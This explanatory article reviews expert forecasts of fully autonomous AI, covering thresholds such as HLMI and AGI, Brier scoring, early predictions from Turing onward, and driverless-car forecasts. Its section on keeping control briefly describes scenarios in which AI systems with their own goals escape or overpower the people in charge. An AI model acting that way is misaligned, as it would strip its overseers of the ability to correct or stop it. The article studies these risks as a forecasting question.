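# Expert predictions of fully autonomous AI and of whether humans will keep control of it

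## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is stated and scored

Fully autonomous AI is AI that can carry out whole jobs or projects, including planning and recovering from errors, without a person directing or checking the steps. Researchers have tried for more than seventy years to predict when it will arrive, and have argued over whether people could keep it under control. Company leaders, professional forecasters and statistical modellers have since joined them. Many call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Forecasters set different thresholds, so a predicted date is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold it refers to.

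### Capability, deployment and autonomy

Each month, a bakery's bookkeeper reads the timesheets, asks for any that are missing, works out overtime and tax, and sends the payments. A program has the *capability* to do this job if it could produce a correct payroll from the same papers, even if no bakery has bought it. *Deployment* begins when the bakery uses the program to pay its staff. The program has *autonomy* if it runs the whole month's payroll, including asking for missing timesheets and catching its own mistakes, while nobody directs or checks it. If the owner approves each payment, the program is deployed but has little autonomy.

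*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is used in products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), so the delay may be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

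People also disagree about how capable AI will become. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Only 5% of US workers thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but over half of Anthropic's staff thought so about their own jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

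### Four thresholds for "human-level" AI

Two of the most quoted thresholds, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. The third was AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its full results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a definition of AGI written for the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that answers forecasting questions every month. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a calculation of how soon AI will take over AI research, uses the automated coder as its milestone.

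| Threshold | Work covered | Standard | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Unaided machines do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, by the wording |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, by the wording |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A system on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
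| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Programming at a leading AI company | AI replaces the entire coding staff | No |

The Forecasting Research Institute's own wording varies. In a footnote, it describes its threshold as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar for skill. The AI Futures Project has mostly given up the term AGI because people define it so differently. Under a looser definition, AGI can even be something that already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of respondents in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers answered that it does.

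One person can give dates decades apart for these thresholds without contradicting herself. She might expect the automated coder in 2031, LEAP's AGI in 2045 and FAOL in 2090. Programming is a single occupation, and a computer can test much of the output. LEAP's AGI adds every other desk job, and FAOL adds jobs such as electrician and surgeon, which need robots as well as software. Requiring every occupation also makes the date later, because the threshold isn't met until the last one can be automated. If ten hard-to-automate occupations each had an independent 50% chance of being automatable by 2060, the chance that all ten were would be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. In practice, progress in one occupation would help with the others, so the true figure would be much higher, but it could not exceed 50%.

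This reasoning does not justify the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 survey put the 50% dates at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and the next round, taken in December 2024, put them at 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found a wide gap in the first round. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not show that any one person believed both dates. Grace and colleagues suspect a framing effect. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last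 automated. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Both definitions in the survey carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so Sarma and colleagues are mistaken when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. For the same reason, slow adoption is not the explanation, although some respondents may have overlooked the instruction.

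### What it means to keep control

Human control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems, and to go on making the decisions that matter to them. It has to be judged at three scales. A bakery owner controls *one system* if she can see what her payroll program did, correct it and switch it off. An *institution* can lose control even if it can switch off any one program. For example, a city government that has handed payroll, hiring and purchasing to AI might be unable to change how it spends money because nobody on the staff knows how to do the work any more. *Humanity* keeps control if people collectively can still decide where their societies should go and take them there.

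*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts that do not work against each other. On this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best humans) can cause the loss. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have been possible for a long time, so a forecast of "loss of control" in their sense covers many events that most forecasters do not intend to predict.

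Other authors mean something narrower, and they do not agree on how narrow. Reviewing published definitions, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for people to regain control, while the International AI Safety Report describes a state with no clear path back. They propose three degrees, according to how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop:

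- *deviation*, which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain;
- *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost;
- *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They leave out disempowerment, a severe and lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, whether or not people die. AI Impacts instead combined extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question, which asked for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause either outcome. A respondent who thought a temporary loss of control was likely but a permanent catastrophe was unlikely should have given a low probability.

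The loss may also be sudden or gradual. In a sudden loss, capable AI systems with goals of their own escape or overpower the people in charge within a short period. In a gradual loss, people hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer steer the economy or the state. This could happen without any system rebelling. A sudden loss would probably have a date, but a gradual one would have no date that everybody recognised, so a forecast of it needs a measurable sign, chosen in advance, that control has been lost.

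Timing and control are separate questions. Someone may expect automated coders by 2029 and still think they will be easy to supervise. The two questions are connected because the date determines how long people have to prepare, as Portfolio notes when it reports the survey's estimates. But people may have less time than a forecast for AGI suggests. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology could come before AGI, however it is defined.

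### How to write down a date forecast

A careful forecaster gives a cumulative probability curve, F(t), rather than a single year. F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t, so it never falls as t increases. The *median* of the forecast is the year at which F(t) reaches 50%.

Few people can draw such a curve from memory, so AI Impacts asked for three points. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of smooth curves, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year to get the group's forecast. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

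A median alone can mislead badly. If one respondent is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2070, their average curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there for forty years, and no single median year describes both of them. A real forecast can be nearly as lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures Project's model, gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median was less than seven years away, but he left a 10% chance that the wait would last about sixty years or more. He has since revised these dates.

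Many forecasts are *conditional*, meaning they apply only if a stated condition is met. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruption. The AI Futures Project made explicit in its August 2026 update that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If governments halted development next year, those forecasts would no longer apply, but that would not make them wrong. For the same reason, they are not predictions of what will actually happen.

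The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert gives a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Readers often drop that condition. Without it, the chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The panel's unconditional 50% date therefore falls between those years, later than the usual headline date of 2050. These results are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

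### Resolving and scoring a forecast

*Resolution* means deciding, by rules fixed in advance, whether the event happened. Without such rules, a forecaster can argue afterwards about what the words meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises this problem among other complaints. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise statement and for intermediate predictions.

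LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and then ten years of argument about it should answer 2055. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how readers misread the results of another LEAP question. Panelists had predicted what share of their colleagues would choose each of several scenarios, and readers took those shares for the probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who is sure that 23 in 100 colleagues will pick a scenario may give the scenario itself a different probability. The institute later corrected the wording of its report.

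Once questions have resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster's score is the average of her squared errors, so lower is better. Suppose she answers two questions about the bakery. She gives an 80% chance that the program will run next year's payroll without a correction from anyone, and it does. She gives a 30% chance that the bakery will let its bookkeeper go, and it does not. Her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so her score is 0.065. A colleague who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Another who answers 100% to both questions scores 0 on the payroll and 1 on the bookkeeper, an average of 0.5, which is worse than answering 50% to both.

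Nobody can score a forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 until that year, unless AGI arrives sooner. Even then, the 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived, so the score is almost no help in judging a forecaster who gives only a median. A useful score needs the forecaster's probabilities for other years too. Predictions that humans will permanently lose control are also hard to score because humans who still have control could lose it later, and if they do, there may be nobody keeping score.

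One partial check is to score the early part of a forecast curve. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. The penalty for that forecast is only 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived by then, and 0.81 if it has. A sceptic who had said 1% would score almost the same if HLMI has not arrived, so that outcome would do little to distinguish the two views.

Near-term milestones separate them better. In spring 2026 LEAP asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 3 from the public. Before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, which exceeded the public's median with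 more than seven months of the year left. This is some evidence of how well these groups judge the pace of software automation, but little evidence of how well they judge the automation of physical work such as an electrician's.

A forecaster can also publish a detailed scenario and compare events with it. The AI Futures Project did this with *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, and estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The group chose the measures and scored its own forecast, though it did record misses, including a predicted consolidation of Chinese AI projects that had not happened.

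The last check is to look at how forecasts are revised, which can be done before the outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier year next time should name it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to something. The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round of the survey since 2016, though the respondents were not the same people each time. Forecasters can also revise a date because they have improved their method. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less because of what AI systems had done in the meantime.

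## Early predictions by individual researchers, 1950 to 2012

Most early predictions named one date and gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. But most of their deadlines have passed, so we can check what happened. Forecasters who got the date wrong may have known what work was needed but misjudged how long it would take. Or they may have misunderstood what the task required, in which case moving the date by a few years would not have corrected the forecast.

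The mathematician Alan Turing made the first prediction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four more in a November 1957 speech and published them in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their wording. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many later predictions to their original texts, including those of Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, and the mathematician I. J. Good. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of the whole record, includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a secondary list, gives the date the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge published his predicted date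 in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average interrogator has at most a "70 per cent chance" of telling computer from person | About 2000 | Met by 2023 | Date, and the size of machine needed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Date, and what chess requires |
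| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; a program proved a long-standing conjecture in 1996 | Date, and what discovery requires |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer writes music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Disputable | Wording too loose to score |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements" | 1967 | Missed; computer models became one approach among several | The direction of psychology |
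| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed | Date and task |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed | Date and task |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Missed | Date and task |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Missed | Task: faster computers were not enough |
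| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Missed; he allowed until 2030 | Date, at least |
| Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | 2029 | Open; the tests passed so far were much shorter than the one he agreed to | None so far |

### What the tasks turned out to require

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. In 1950, Turing expected that in about fifty years interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Jones and Bergen ran a public online version for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), and the language model GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best instructions. In their controlled two-player test, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the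 time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. Interrogators reached the 30% error rate in Turing's three-player format about 75 years after his prediction, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When the experimenters told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it over the actual person 73% of the time.

Turing's estimate of the work was much less accurate. He thought he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce about a billion digits (1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹), and he thought the machine would need only a billion binary digits of storage. He doubted that it would have to run any faster than the machines of 1950. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had more storage than that, but nobody had a program that played the imitation game well. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which interrogators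 picked as the human 56% of the time in the 2025 test, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at one binary digit each, they would take up about 400 times the storage Turing allowed. He was closer on method. He thought writing the whole program by hand would be slow, so he suggested building a machine that could learn as a child does, and the systems that eventually passed did learn from examples.

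Passing is also weaker evidence of general ability than it may sound. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, fooled people in 22 to 23% of games across the three studies, only a few points below Turing's mark. In the 2023 study, interrogators judged mainly by linguistic style and social and emotional traits. A program can hold a five-minute conversation without being able to run a bakery's payroll for a month. Kurzweil agreed to a much harder test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. The bet's published rules require each of three judges to interview every candidate for two hours. Five-minute conversations do not meet those terms, so his prediction is still open.

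Chess took forty years instead of the ten Simon and Newell predicted. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. According to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue could only play chess. The 1996 theorem in the table is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had posed in the 1930s, so the program proved the theorem but didn't come up with it. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music when Simon gave the speech, but he and Newell never said which critics had to approve. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found this kind of imprecision often enough to doubt that much can be learned from old long-range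 forecasts.

The four predictions had critics at the time. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in a *Letter to the Editor* with mock advice to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958) and answered them one by one. Simon never backed down from the predictions. In 1998, a year after Deep Blue's victory and thirty-one years after the deadline, he called them a highly successful exercise in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

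### Three quotations that need their context

Writers often date Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because the surrounding passage describes which jobs people would keep. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, an argument that Langlois (2002) examines at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Suppose a machine does a bakery's accounts ten times as well as a person and ices cakes twice as well. The owner gains most by giving the machine the accounts and leaving the icing to people, even though the machine is better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This limits his prediction about employment but hardly limits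 his claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim proved wrong.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. This is the most extreme of the early predictions, but Minsky may never have made it. He denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher whom the reporter Brad Darrach had interviewed, complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Turing's first name wrong and claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's signed texts are more cautious, though still far too optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime, which ended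 in 2016. In 1967 he gave the time as "within a generation".

Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. The 1965 prediction is the only entry in the table that gives even a rough probability. That probability was above 50% and no such machine was built by 2000, so the prediction scores worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

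### The collected predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to look beyond famous examples. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He also included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he disowns in *AI timeline prediction data*.

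The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many forecasters nevertheless chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

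They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis, also found little evidence for the law. If the law held, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

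Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their published spreadsheet has no column for expertise. It has a column for the kind of reasoning behind each prediction, where 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. A researcher who argued from a model of computing power would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appear in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* reporter, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

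When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, the groups no longer looked alike:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The finding that predictions cluster holds up better than the claim about expertise. Across the two mislabelled groups combined, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) gave a wait of 16 to 25 years, and this figure doesn't depend on the labels. But that range was most popular among people working on AGI and futurists, while ordinary AI researchers were almost as likely to expect a wait of more than 75 years as one of 16 to 25.

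AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. If someone wrote that AI would come within a hundred years, Armstrong's rule could treat this as a range and record fifty years. AI Impacts recorded a hundred, as the earliest date by which the writer had committed to AI being more likely than not. The median date moved from 2030 to 2037. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that this gap is more likely to reflect a selection effect than greater knowledge among AGI researchers, since people who expect quick progress are more likely to enter the field. It estimates the resulting bias at decades.

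The collection has two more biases. Surveys of similar people tended to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements did, possibly because people with exciting predictions are keener to publish them. The forecasters were also a narrow group, as Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 were early AI scientists, members of a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

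### Why experts may be poor judges of AI timing

Armstrong and Sotala's second argument does not depend on the spreadsheet and draws on the psychology of expertise. James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman, Gary Klein and other psychologists have found that experts tend to do well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and analyse it objectively, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. A bookkeeper who miscalculates overtime learns of the mistake on payday, and after a few years she makes few such mistakes. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years makes the prediction once, about a machine that has never existed, and may retire before learning the result. Practice at building AI systems therefore gives little training in predicting when other people will build better ones.

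How well anyone can predict AI also depends on the kind of work that remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady effort and money, from insight. Experienced managers can estimate grind reasonably well, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture, and the ideas still missing from AI may not even have names. Turing's calculation about sixty programmers is an estimate of grind, and so are the forecasts by Moravec and others of when computers would match the brain's processing power. To predict AI from a hardware forecast, a forecaster also has to show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out this step.

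This argument is a good reason for wide error bars, but not for expecting experts to err in a particular direction. The conditions it describes also change. Armstrong and Sotala themselves recommend breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions, which gives forecasters results to learn from. LEAP's short-term questions about software tasks now do the same.

### Whether old failures count against new forecasts

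When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, human-level AI did not exist, so every dated prediction of its arrival had either failed or not yet come due. The record could not have contained a success, which weakens the argument that forecasters must be wrong now because they have always been wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, all predictions of earlier dates will have failed, including any for 2039.

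Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed predictions with the whole collection has a related flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates with an invented example. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, forecasters split evenly between predicting AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, the failed predictions consist of three groups of ten-year predictions, two of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, though only a third of all predictions were, because short predictions fail first. So if the failures look like the whole collection, recent forecasters must have been predicting differently from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

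AI Impacts found that people predicted similar waits for AI before and after 2000. This is worrying for current forecasters, because one might expect forty years of extra information about AI to have changed the waits if forecasters were using it. But a constant wait does not prove that forecasters were careless or inconsistent. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived will always put the 50% date about 23 years ahead. All six statements from before 1980, however, predicted waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time (0.5 to the sixth power).

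Those six are a poor guide to what their contemporaries expected, however. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than fifty years. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers made no forecast at all, and suspects that doubters had less reason to write one down. The bold predictions got into print and then into histories of the field. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 missed predictions since 1950, of which only two were too pessimistic. The list includes only misses by design, so it cannot show how often optimists are wrong, and it leaves out sceptics who gave no deadline.

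The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is one of the two pessimists, because of his doubts about computer chess in the 1960s. In a talk, Armstrong compares him with the founders of the field, who expected at the 1956 Dartmouth conference to come close to AGI within a few months' work. Nine years later, Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report but found its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant that it could not do it with the hand-written rules of the time. He was right about those methods, but people later tried others.

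Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was doubtful but did not rule anything out. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple, describable function. That is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's language models. Two years later he wrote, also correctly, that he expected few spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within "the next decade or two". Shannon gave no date for human-level AI, so he would not appear in a collection of dated predictions.

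## Driverless cars as a test of autonomy forecasts

Driverless cars allow a fairer test of forecasting than the early predictions of human-level AI do, because some of the forecasts about driverless cars could have come true by now. Driving a taxi is a whole job that includes planning and recovering from mistakes, and companies promised that machines would do it alone by particular years. Most of those years have passed, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities.

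### The levels of driving automation

The engineering standards body SAE International divides driving automation into six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018).

| Level | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
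| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4, high | Does all the driving within set limits, even if nobody answers a request for help | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5, full | Does all the driving wherever and whenever a human driver could manage | Nothing |

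Engineers call the limits on a Level 4 feature its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature that works only in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The levels describe features rather than cars. A Tesla Model Y runs as a taxi in Dallas without supervision, while a customer's Model Y still needs a driver to watch the road.

A company can meet a Level 4 forecast in one suburb with wide, dry streets, because it chooses the conditions its cars must handle. Level 5 requires a car to handle every road and all weather that people can, much as full automation of labor requires automating every occupation. A promise of "self-driving cars" by a certain year is therefore hard to score unless the speaker named a level or described the service. As of January 2026, nobody claimed to have reached Level 5, according to the roboticist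 Rodney Brooks, whose *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reviews his own forecasts and the industry's.

### What companies promised

Keenable's list of missed predictions includes four that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made about cars and two that John Zimmer of the ride-hailing company Lyft made in 2016. Brooks keeps a separate list of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. The levels below are inferred from the predictions' wording.

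| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Level implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | A car drives itself from coast to coast | 2017 | None; a single demonstration | Missed |
| Musk | Full self-driving with no hands on the wheel | 2020 | Unclear; a driver can take her hands off the wheel and still supervise | Missed |
| Musk | A million robotaxis | 2020 | At least 4 | Missed; about 1,300 in December 2026 |
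| Musk | A taxi service starts in Austin with nobody supervising the cars | 2025 | 4 | Missed; the service started with safety staff in the cars |
| Zimmer | Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars | 2021 | At least 4 | Missed |
| Zimmer | Private car ownership nearly ends | 2025 | At least 4, with mass adoption | Missed |
| Executives on Brooks's list | Eighteen separate predictions | 2025 or earlier | Various | All missed |

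Brooks adds that none of the eighteen had come true even by January 2026. He doesn't count services that rely on remote staff, so a more lenient judge might say that some came true late.

Musk missed his later targets by less. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30. He also wanted Tesla to operate in six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, including Dallas and Miami, but it reached none of them on time. By August 2026 the Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors, as Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026), and by the autumn Tesla was operating in Dallas and Miami. Musk's pay package now includes a target of a million robotaxis.

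### The service in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By October it operated in 15 US cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Hubbard (2026) analysed the data Waymo files with California's regulator and found 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

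Waymo's driverless service is still limited to mapped areas, which the company expands in steps. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion across five areas in one week in October. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began a gradual return at the end of July. In January, Brooks noted that Waymo had given no date for starting in cities with heavy snow. By September it was opening to riders in Denver (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), though a September opening does not show whether the service can handle winter driving.

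The service is also small and expensive. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, about a thousandth of Uber's 13.5 billion trips. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

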